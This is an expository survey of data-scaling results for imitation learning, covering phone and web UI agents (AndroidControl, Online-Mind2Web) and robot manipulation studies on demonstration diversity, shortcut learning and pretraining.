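In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out how many demonstrations such policies need. Mind2Web was too small for this, so they built AndroidControl, which has 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 tasks in 833 Android apps. Twenty trained annotators recorded the demonstrations over a year, operating real phones through a web page. The annotators chose the apps themselves, and in the last four months they played invented characters with different jobs and hobbies to make the tasks more varied.

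Each demonstration has a high-level instruction that states the whole goal, such as setting an alarm for 6 a.m. on Saturdays. Before every action, the annotator also typed a low-level instruction, such as "set the hours to 6". A policy that receives the low-level instruction only has to find the right control, while one that receives just the goal must also work out what to do next.

One test set comes from the same mix of apps and tasks as the training data. Three others contain unseen apps, unseen tasks, or apps from unseen categories. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, PaLM 2S, on random samples of the training demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of steps correct, with the three unfamiliar sets averaged:

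| Demonstrations | High-level, familiar | High-level, unfamiliar | Low-level, familiar | Low-level, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

With 100 demonstrations, the policy did almost as well on unfamiliar material as on familiar material. With all the demonstrations, it did worse on unfamiliar material, by 12 points on high-level instructions and 6 points on low-level ones. Much of what the policy learned from the extra demonstrations was therefore specific to the apps and tasks they covered. The ability to find a named button transfers better to a new app than the ability to plan the steps of a task there.

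With the full training data, high-level scores were 58.5% on unseen apps, 59.6% on unseen tasks and 57.4% on unseen categories. These similar scores are weak evidence that the three kinds of novelty are equally hard, because the test sets share many tasks. Input quality mattered more than any of the three. The policy reads a text list of the elements on the screen, which popular apps tend to label better. On a sample of 500 steps, it got 82.5% right in Google's apps and 58.7% in other companies' apps.

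### From 13,604 demonstrations to 150 million

Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, N. For high-level instructions, fitting lines to their published scores gives roughly

$$\text{familiar: } 17.8+12.9\log_{10}N, \qquad \text{unfamiliar: } 21.2+9.4\log_{10}N.$$

Ten times as much data adds about 13 points on familiar material and 9 on unfamiliar material. They extended their own lines to estimate how many demonstrations a policy would need:

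| Target | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step tasks | 2 million | 150 million |

The paper's conclusion gives the first figure as 1 million, but 500,000 fits its scores better. The last row requires 99% of steps to be correct, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. Reaching that accuracy on unfamiliar material would take 11,000 times as many demonstrations as the training set contains. Li and colleagues judge that more demonstrations alone may not be enough for high-level tasks outside the training distribution.

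Their estimate of 60 million demonstrations may be too low. On unfamiliar high-level tasks, successive tenfold increases from 10 to 10,000 demonstrations added 12, 9 and 7 percentage points. If every further tenfold increase added 7 points, getting 95% of steps right would take about 2 billion demonstrations. However, the figures come from one model, and the team trained a different number of its weights at 1,000 demonstrations than at 100, which could have affected the trend. Larger samples also included more apps, so the results don't separate the effect of more recordings from that of more varied ones.

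### A right answer marked wrong

Suppose the task is to find black men's running shoes in size 10 for under $100. The person who recorded it took six steps. They typed "running shoes", clicked Search, and then set four filters in this order: men's, black, size 10, and under $100.

The first agent tries to set the colour before anything else. At step 3 it clicks "black" where the recording has "men's", so the step counts as wrong. The test then ignores that click and presents the recorded page for step 4, with "men's" already set. The agent clicks "black" again, which is now correct, and matches the recording on the remaining steps. It gets five of the six steps right, or 83%, and fails the task.

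The second agent follows the recorded order but clicks size 11. It also gets 83% and fails the task. The two agents get the same two offline scores, although only the first would have found the right shoes on the real website.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their test penalises valid alternative routes. They accept equivalent elements on the same page, such as a button and the text inside it, but miss some. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent lost credit for choosing a nested element that did the same thing as the recorded one. The agent was also accustomed to clicking a text box before typing, whereas the correct action in Mind2Web is to type immediately. D3IL's behaviour entropy is higher for a policy that solves a task in several ways, but a test with one recording per task counts every other solution as an error.

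This limits step accuracy. If one step in ten has two equally good actions, and nothing indicates which one the person chose, a policy that never makes a mistake will still match only about 95% of steps. To reach 99%, it would also have to predict arbitrary choices. The extrapolated figure of 150 million demonstrations may therefore be partly a result of how steps are scored.

### Why 95% per step can mean 36% per task

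Offline step accuracy can also make a policy look better than it is. If errors are independent, a policy with step accuracy *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 95% accuracy and 20 steps,

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

To complete 95% of 20-step tasks, the policy would need about 99.7% accuracy per step.

In AndroidControl, the policy trained on all the data got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks. Its step accuracy at those lengths was between 64% and 71%, so the formula gives 11–18% for five steps and 7–13% for six. In Mind2Web, the formula gives less than 1% for a task of average length at 52% step accuracy, but the policy got 5.2% of tasks right. Short tasks raise the policy's figure, and errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, leaving some easy ones with no errors.

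The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. A real agent may remove a wrong filter after applying it, but offline evaluation doesn't allow this. In AndroidControl, the policy given only the goal recognised that a task was finished in 39% of cases and tried to keep scrolling in 31%, a weakness that would matter more on a real phone.

### Moving the test to live websites

One way to avoid these problems is to run the agent on the real website and judge the result. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) found a large difference between offline and live results for the same kind of agent, mainly because there are several ways to complete a task. GPT-4V completed 50% of tasks on live websites, but only with perfect help in locating the elements for its actions.

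In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a benchmark called Online-Mind2Web. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated recordings. Their new set has 300 tasks on 136 websites, including 167 unchanged tasks from Mind2Web. At least two people judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

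Four of the six agents tested on Online-Mind2Web completed between 28% and 31% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and OpenAI's Operator 61.3%. Developers had reported scores of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark. An agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

Operator often rechecked the task and corrected missing or wrong filters. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. An offline test would have marked much of that useful exploration as wrong. Most of its failures still involved filters and sorting, such as applying the wrong price range.

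Scores in live testing depend on the judge, which is usually a language model because human judges are expensive. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge matched human judgments about 85% of the time. Operator scored 71.8% with GPT-4o as the judge and 58.3% with o4-mini. Scores also depend on the software around the model. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, from an agent based on GPT-5. The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots* reports 57.7% for a different agent based on GPT-5.

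### How much of a 2026 score comes from imitation?

By late 2026, the best reported scores on Online-Mind2Web were above 90%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for a model that worked only from screenshots. General models also do well on other browser work. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the top three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in online versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Such models are trained on huge amounts of text and images as well as examples of computer use, and also with reinforcement learning, so their scores don't measure what imitation alone can achieve.

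MolmoWeb, an open agent from the research institute Ai2, comes closer to a test of imitation. According to *MolmoWeb Open Visual Web Agent and Open Data for the Open Web*, its training data include about 30,000 human demonstrations and over 100,000 synthetic ones. Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B* gives a score of 35.3% for a single attempt. When one success in four attempts at a task was enough, the score rose to 60.5%, so the agent could often do a task it did not do reliably.

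Reinforcement learning can build on such occasional successes. *OpenWebRL* (2026) first trained its agent on only 412 demonstrations, all generated by a larger model, because too much imitation might limit what the agent could learn later. The agent then practised on its own through reinforcement learning. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a new version of Ai2's agent. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) attributes the new version's gains to practice on real sites, with a language model judging each attempt.

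| Agent | Training | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb, 8 billion parameters | Mainly human and synthetic demonstrations | 35.3% |
| MolmoWeb 2, 4 billion | Includes reinforcement learning | 60.3% |
| MolmoWeb 2, 27 billion | Includes reinforcement learning | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 92.8% |

MolmoWeb 2 with 4 billion parameters did much better than the original MolmoWeb with 8 billion. This suggests that practice adds a lot, but the comparison is loose because the pretrained models, the other training data and the judges may also have differed. Even the 35.3% isn't due to human demonstrations alone, since MolmoWeb also started from a pretrained language model and most of its demonstrations came from programs.

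Offline tests remain in use. In March 2026, the highest step accuracy listed in Wizwand's *Step Execution on Multimodal-Mind2Web*, which covers a version of Mind2Web with screenshots, was 66%. If that were the true chance of a correct action, an agent would finish about 5% of seven-step tasks. Live scores are much higher, and although they belong to other agents, the gap is hard to explain unless offline tests reject many good actions. *ScaleCUA* (2025) still used AndroidControl as an offline test, but *ScaleTrack* (2025) found that earlier work had given policies different inputs on AndroidControl's high-level part, so scores reported for that part may not be comparable.

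Developers now rely less on people to record every task. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a shift towards mixed data sources whose results a program can verify. *TeleTune* (2026) reuses old demonstrations from Mind2Web by converting them into written advice for an agent on live websites. It instructs the agent to combine the relevant parts of the demonstrations rather than follow any one from start to finish.

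## How far more varied robot data extends generalisation, since 2024

Most failures of generalisation may come from gaps in what the demonstrations cover, which recordings from more places, with more objects, would fill. For example, a policy that works in one kitchen and fails in the next may have failed only because it lacked recordings from a second kitchen. RageVLA succeeded with moved objects on LIBERO after training on rearranged scenes, which supports this idea. AndroidControl suggests that filling the gaps could take many more demonstrations, because extra phone demonstrations helped less on unfamiliar apps than on familiar ones.

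A demonstration in a new place can rule out a wrong rule that another demonstration in the old place can't. Suppose someone demonstrates putting a computer mouse on its pad, at a desk where the pad lies beside a lamp. The demonstration fits both "put it on the pad" and "put it beside the lamp". If half of all desks have a lamp beside the pad, the wrong rule has a 50% chance of fitting a demonstration at one new desk, but only a 3% chance of fitting demonstrations at five new desks. Fifty more demonstrations at the first desk would leave the wrong rule as plausible as before.

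### Thirty-two places, one object in each

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much generalisation improves when demonstrations cover more places and objects. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that people could carry from place to place without a robot. Most of the recordings covered two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tilts it as if pouring into a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

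For each task, they built three datasets: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. Every object or place had about 120 demonstrations. They then trained diffusion policies on parts of each dataset and tested them only with unfamiliar objects, in unfamiliar places, or both. Testers gave each step of a rollout up to three points, which the team rescaled so that a perfect rollout scores 1. The policies ran in shuffled order from the same starting arrangement, and the testers didn't know which one they were scoring. The study took more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot.

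These are the scores for policies trained on all the demonstrations from the chosen objects or places:

| Objects or places in training | Pouring, new object | Pouring, new place | Pouring, both new | Mouse, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
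| 32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The lower rows also contain more demonstrations, but the published scores can be compared at a fixed number of demonstrations. With about 450 demonstrations of the mouse task, the score was 0.39 when they came from four places and 0.85 when they came from 32. The corresponding scores for pouring were 0.59 and 0.77.

Adding more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 places, scores stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. In a separate test with 16 places and four objects in each, 6,400 demonstrations produced no better results than 800. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

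They tried this recipe on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates on the four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5% in eight unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Each rate comes from 40 rollouts, so the 95% confidence interval around 85% runs from 71% to 93%. Success also varied between places, and in one, pouring succeeded in only two of five attempts.

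This is strong evidence that imitation learning can handle changes in appearance and layout when the demonstrations vary in those respects. The evidence doesn't extend to new tasks, because each policy was trained and tested on the same single task.

### How to read the exponent

Let X be the number of places, each with its own object, and let Y be the distance from a perfect score. Lin and colleagues found that their results roughly follow a power law,

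$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha}.$$

This power law is a straight line with slope α on a graph with logarithmic axes. Fitting it to the published scores gives α = −0.68 for the mouse task and α = −0.58 for pouring.

With α = −0.68, doubling the number of places multiplies the remaining gap to a perfect score by 2^−0.68, or 0.62. A policy that scores 0.60 would reach about 0.75 after one doubling and 0.85 after two. Halving the gap takes 2.8 times as many places. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 30 times as many, so the last few percentage points require by far the most places. On the fitted line, a score of 0.90 needs about 41 places and a score of 0.99 needs 1,191.

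The second figure is a forecast that Lin and colleagues did not test. The line is based on six points and assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. If one unfamiliar mouse in fifty is too flat for the gripper, the score will stay below 0.99 however many desks the policy was trained on.

Greater variety also helped in later work, but not always at this rate. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a policy for an artificial hand succeeded with 27% of unfamiliar objects after training on 10 objects and 42% after training on 100. The failure rate fell from 73% to 58%, an exponent of only about −0.1, and the gains shrank beyond about 75 objects. Success also rose from 44% to 57% when the number of training rooms increased from two to eight.

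The survey *Physical AI* (Gao et al.) cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computing power, but it notes that controlled studies remain rare. A power law is therefore a reasonable description of many results, but an exponent measured on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth (success across more settings) as largely separate from depth (success at tasks that demand more accuracy), so recording demonstrations in a hundred more kitchens may do little to help a robot insert a tight-fitting plug.

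### Unseen homes and simulated kitchens

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a similar test in people's homes by the developers of π0.5. They trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations while keeping the number of distinct training samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations nearly matched a model trained on data from the test homes.

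A robot may fail in a new home because the home is unfamiliar or because the task is hard anywhere. The last comparison helps separate these causes, since a model that has already trained in the home faces only the second problem. If the two models perform almost equally well, unfamiliarity has little effect. The comparison also suggests that the narrow fine-tuning data explain much of π0.5's failure on LIBERO.

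RoboCasa365 allows larger experiments because its kitchens are simulated. Nasiriany and colleagues built the 2,500 training kitchens from only 50 floor plans, copied from homes for sale across the United States, by combining each with 50 styles of appliances and surfaces. Ten other kitchens serve as the targets, with appliances and surfaces that appear in none of the training kitchens.

Their main experiment on data variety changed the number of tasks. GR00T N1.5 first trained on different amounts of data from the 2,500 kitchens, then on 50 human demonstrations of each target task in the target kitchens. These are the success rates, in percent:

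| First stage of training | Single skills | Multi-step tasks in the first stage | Multi-step tasks absent from it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 21.0 |
| 50 tasks, human demonstrations | 52.0 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| 300 tasks, human demonstrations | 57.0 | 28.7 | 32.3 | 40.0 |
| 300 tasks, plus synthetic demonstrations | 56.9 | 25.4 | 22.7 | 35.9 |

Going from 50 tasks to 300 helped most on the multi-step tasks that the first stage of training didn't include. The larger set also had six times as many demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. However, the smaller set already covered all the other target tasks, so the added demonstrations were all of non-target tasks, and they still helped.

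Adding the synthetic demonstrations made the results worse. A program generated 1,615 hours of them, about four times the length of the human data, by adapting human recordings of 60 single skills. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the decline to the uneven quality of the synthetic data. The mixture may also matter, since hundreds of hours of single skills could teach a policy to stop after the first step. *RoboCasa* (2024), which introduced the earlier version of the benchmark, had found a clear benefit from more synthetic data.

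The policy trained on all the first-stage data, without any demonstrations from the target kitchens, succeeded at 41.9% of single-skill attempts there and at almost none of the multi-step tasks. The earlier result for single skills in the training kitchens was 43.0%, so unfamiliar kitchens seem to have lowered single-skill success only slightly, although the training data for the two figures differ.

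### Which kinds of variety help?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, asked whether it also helps to vary the tasks, the robots and the people. They used AgiBot World, a set of over a million demonstrations on one model of two-armed robot, and took a tenth of it in three ways:

- all the recordings from a tenth of the settings, such as kitchen counters and dining tables
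- a tenth of the tasks, chosen for their similarity to the test tasks
- a tenth of the recordings of every task

Each policy was trained on one of these sets, then on demonstrations of four test tasks such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. The average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The policy trained on the third set scored highest even though a smaller share of that set's recordings contained the skills the test required (59%, compared with 71% for the second). A likely reason is that unrelated tasks share a lot of what a policy has to learn. For example, a robot that has stacked cups in fifty rooms has seen cups in many kinds of light, which also helps it pour.

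With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the third set scored 0.13 higher than the first and 0.08 higher than the second. Shi and colleagues conclude that scene variety matters more than skill variety. However, the 0.05 difference between those margins is small for ten trials per task and condition, and data from a tenth of the settings probably also covers fewer tasks.

When they added demonstrations while keeping the full mixture of tasks, the score rose from 0.28 with none of this data to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so doubling the data removes about 5% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap would take almost 6,000 times as much data. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' steeper exponents, which describe the effect of adding places for a single task rather than demonstrations of a fixed mixture of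 tasks.

One study found that training on a variety of robots was unnecessary in its tests. It compared two versions of the same policy, one trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE) and the other only on AgiBot World's single robot. OXE pools recordings from 22 kinds of robot, including the arm used in one of the tests. With 125 demonstrations per task on the simulated test arm, the OXE version did slightly better. With 250 the two were level, and with more the AgiBot World version did better. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot World version scored 0.43 on average and the OXE version 0.38.

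Transfer between robots is plausible because two arms with different joints can move a gripper along the same path, and following that path is most of what a task requires. But the two datasets also differ in quality and consistency, so while the result shows that good data from one robot can be enough, it doesn't show that adding data from other robots is useless.

Variety among operators did harm, and Shi and colleagues attribute much of the harm to differences in speed. Two operators may move a slice of bread along the same line, but one covers 20 cm in a 30-action chunk and the other covers 10 cm. The policy then has two different targets for the same starting image, although the difference serves no purpose. They train a small network to predict from the image the distance usually covered in a chunk. If it predicts 15 cm, the program takes 45 of the slow operator's actions, or about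 22 of the fast operator's, and compresses or stretches them into 30.

This removes differences in speed but keeps differences in route, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. Applying it throughout training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times as many demonstrations. This fits the robomimic results, where mixing operators in itself reduced performance. The method needs a robot that can accurately follow the altered movements.

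### A patchwork of narrow datasets

A policy can learn the wrong rule from a varied collection of data if each dataset in the collection is narrow. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this in OXE, which combines datasets from many laboratories. When they told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets, all three kept picking up a coke can, a task from another.

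If one laboratory always films "put the carrot on the plate" from the left, and another always films "put the knife in the sink" from the right, a policy trained on both datasets can choose the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It will then get every training example right but fail when the camera is on the left and the instruction is to put the knife in the sink.

Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor *v*, such as the camera angle, is tied to a relevant factor *u*, such as the object. For two equally large datasets that have no objects and no angles in common, the normalised mutual information is

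$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

C adds up the variety (entropy in bits) of the objects and of the angles within each dataset. With one object and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the tie is complete, with a value of 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3. The camera angle still reveals which laboratory made the recording. The value is lower because knowing the laboratory now leaves four of the eight objects as possible targets for the robot to pick up.

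Overlap between the datasets breaks the link more directly. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for a real robot on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera angle and object. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75% after they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles. No demonstration showed either original object from the other angle, so the policy had to learn from the third object that the angle doesn't matter. The extra data may explain part of the gain, but using software to generate images from the missing angles, without new demonstrations, also raised success to 55%.

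Variety can even create the problem. In a simulated test on LIBERO tasks, the team increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero because each angle identified a task. Recording a hundred tasks in a hundred kitchens, one task per kitchen, risks the same result. It would be safer to record several tasks in each kitchen and each task in several kitchens.

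These controlled tests establish the mechanism, but they don't identify which cues a policy trained on all of OXE relies on. According to Xing and colleagues, the developers of π0.5 mostly avoided OXE and instead used data in which they deliberately fixed some factors and varied others.

### What pretraining contributes

Lin and colleagues' results depend on pretraining as well as on the 32 places. Their policies used DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a huge collection of images. When the team fine-tuned DINOv2 as usual, the pouring policy scored 0.90. A policy trained on the same demonstrations, but with a network of the same design that had not been pretrained, scored 0.03. When the team left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the rest of the policy, the score was 0.00. Varied demonstrations and pretrained vision were both necessary here, so it makes no sense to credit each with a share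 of the 0.90.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, looked at how the value of pretraining changes as demonstrations accumulate. One operator recorded a cheap robot arm putting a green ball in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. Four policies trained on 12 to 200 of these recordings, and Cowling scored 1,340 attempts on the real arm. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no earlier robot training. SmolVLA, a small VLA, and π0.5 had both trained on recordings from other robots. These are the success rates from the main comparison, in percent:

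| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Pretraining gave π0.5 a large lead over ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but no measurable advantage with 100 or more. ACT's lead with 100 or more is uncertain, since each score comes from only 40 attempts. Every π0.5 model also trained for 6,000 steps regardless of dataset size, while the published reference settings use 20,000 or more. Too little training, rather than a limit on what π0.5 can learn, may therefore explain its flat scores and ACT's lead.

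Recordings from the arm and its cameras show where the failures occurred. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it rarely missed or lost it. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 attempts but carried it in only 28 to 31. Its pretraining seems to have helped more with finding the ball than with holding it.

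Some of the scores have little to do with generalisation. SmolVLA's arm never started moving in 47% of attempts. Diffusion Policy had the same fault in 106 of 110 attempts, until Cowling cut the first few seconds of each demonstration, before the operator moved. The policies had learned to stay still, much like the cars in NoCrash. For π0.5, the choice of which weights to fine-tune mattered more than the amount of data. Training a small set of added weights gave 4 successes in 110 attempts, while training the whole action-producing part of the network gave 130 in 200.

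The test covers only new ball positions on one table, the easiest level of generalisation, but it helps interpret the plateau Lin and colleagues found at 50 demonstrations per place. With a single place, ACT improved a lot between 50 and 100 demonstrations, so a policy trained on data with little variety may need more demonstrations per place.

### Eight demonstrations of a related task

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience with similar tasks can make up for having few demonstrations of a new one. It has 30 tasks for simulated robot hands with human-like fingers, and people recorded the demonstrations through virtual-reality hand tracking. The tasks form six families, such as pressing buttons and turning knobs. Each family has four source tasks with 50 demonstrations each and one target task with eight. In the knob family, the source tasks involve a tap,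 a mouse wheel, a coffee machine and a kettle lid, and the target task involves the knob on a dishwasher.

π0.5 had the highest average, at 24.4% over all 30 tasks. On the six target tasks, its average was 12.3%, and no policy exceeded 15%. Source tasks helped only a little. With the eight target demonstrations alone, π0.5 would have averaged 8.1%, so the 200 demonstrations of related tasks added 4.2 points. On five of the targets, that gain was worth about as much as having 16 to 32 target demonstrations instead of eight.

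The order of training mattered too. On the dishwasher knob, π0.5 succeeded in 36% of rollouts when trained on the eight demonstrations alone, 46% when trained on the source and target tasks together, and only 8% when trained on the source tasks first and the target task afterwards. In RoboCasa365, success on single skills similarly fell from 41.5% to 13.9% after the policy was then trained on multi-step tasks. A policy apparently has to keep training on the wider data to benefit from it.

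Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from shared movement, because source tasks from the same family helped most. This fits the results for π0.5 on the dishwasher knob, where knob tasks raised success by 10 points, button tasks raised it by 4, and tasks such as taking a cup from a cabinet lowered it by 4. But for two other policies, the cabinet tasks helped almost as much as the knob tasks (41% against 43%, and 51% against 55%). Each figure comes from 100 rollouts, so those differences are too small to interpret. Some of the gain may come from more practice at controlling the hand rather than from anything about knobs.

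Low scores here can also reflect more than a failure to transfer. π0.5 succeeded in 27.5% of rollouts on the source tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, and four-fifths of all rollouts involved a changed camera, lighting, physics or object position.

### Claims of learning from five demonstrations

In November 2026, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a robot model that predicts future video along with its own movements. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) reports that the model averaged 40% success on 50 tasks without task-specific training, and 95% after fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task. The fine-tuning took 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

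The model had already trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of hand-held gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robot recordings, so five demonstrations of a task were a small addition to its data. Nobody had previously demonstrated the 50 tasks on the target robot, but people may have done something similar in the videos. If all 50 tasks shared one fine-tuning run, the model also learned from 250 demonstrations in that run rather than five.

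This contrasts sharply with Evo-DexBench, where π0.5 scored 12% with eight demonstrations, but the tasks, hands and models all differ. Le Fil Robotique reports a comparable result for GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist AI. Given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input, and no further training, the model averaged 59% success on ten short tasks. Five minutes of task data, equivalent to 10 to 50 demonstrations, raised this to 83%.

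The policies of Lin and colleagues, Cowling, and Cheng and colleagues learned from recordings alone, and GR00T 2's listed training data are all recordings, so none of these figures isolates what a robot gains by practising through trial and error. Measuring that gain would require testing one policy before and after practice, with the same demonstrations and pretraining. Lin and colleagues expect practice to improve on imitation, but left it to later work.

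GR00T 2's 40% success rate is also weaker evidence of missing movements than it seems. On short tasks with one type of arm, marking the points in the image where the robot should grasp and release raised success from 40% to 92%. Like the assisted π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the model could often carry out the movement once it was given the target locations.
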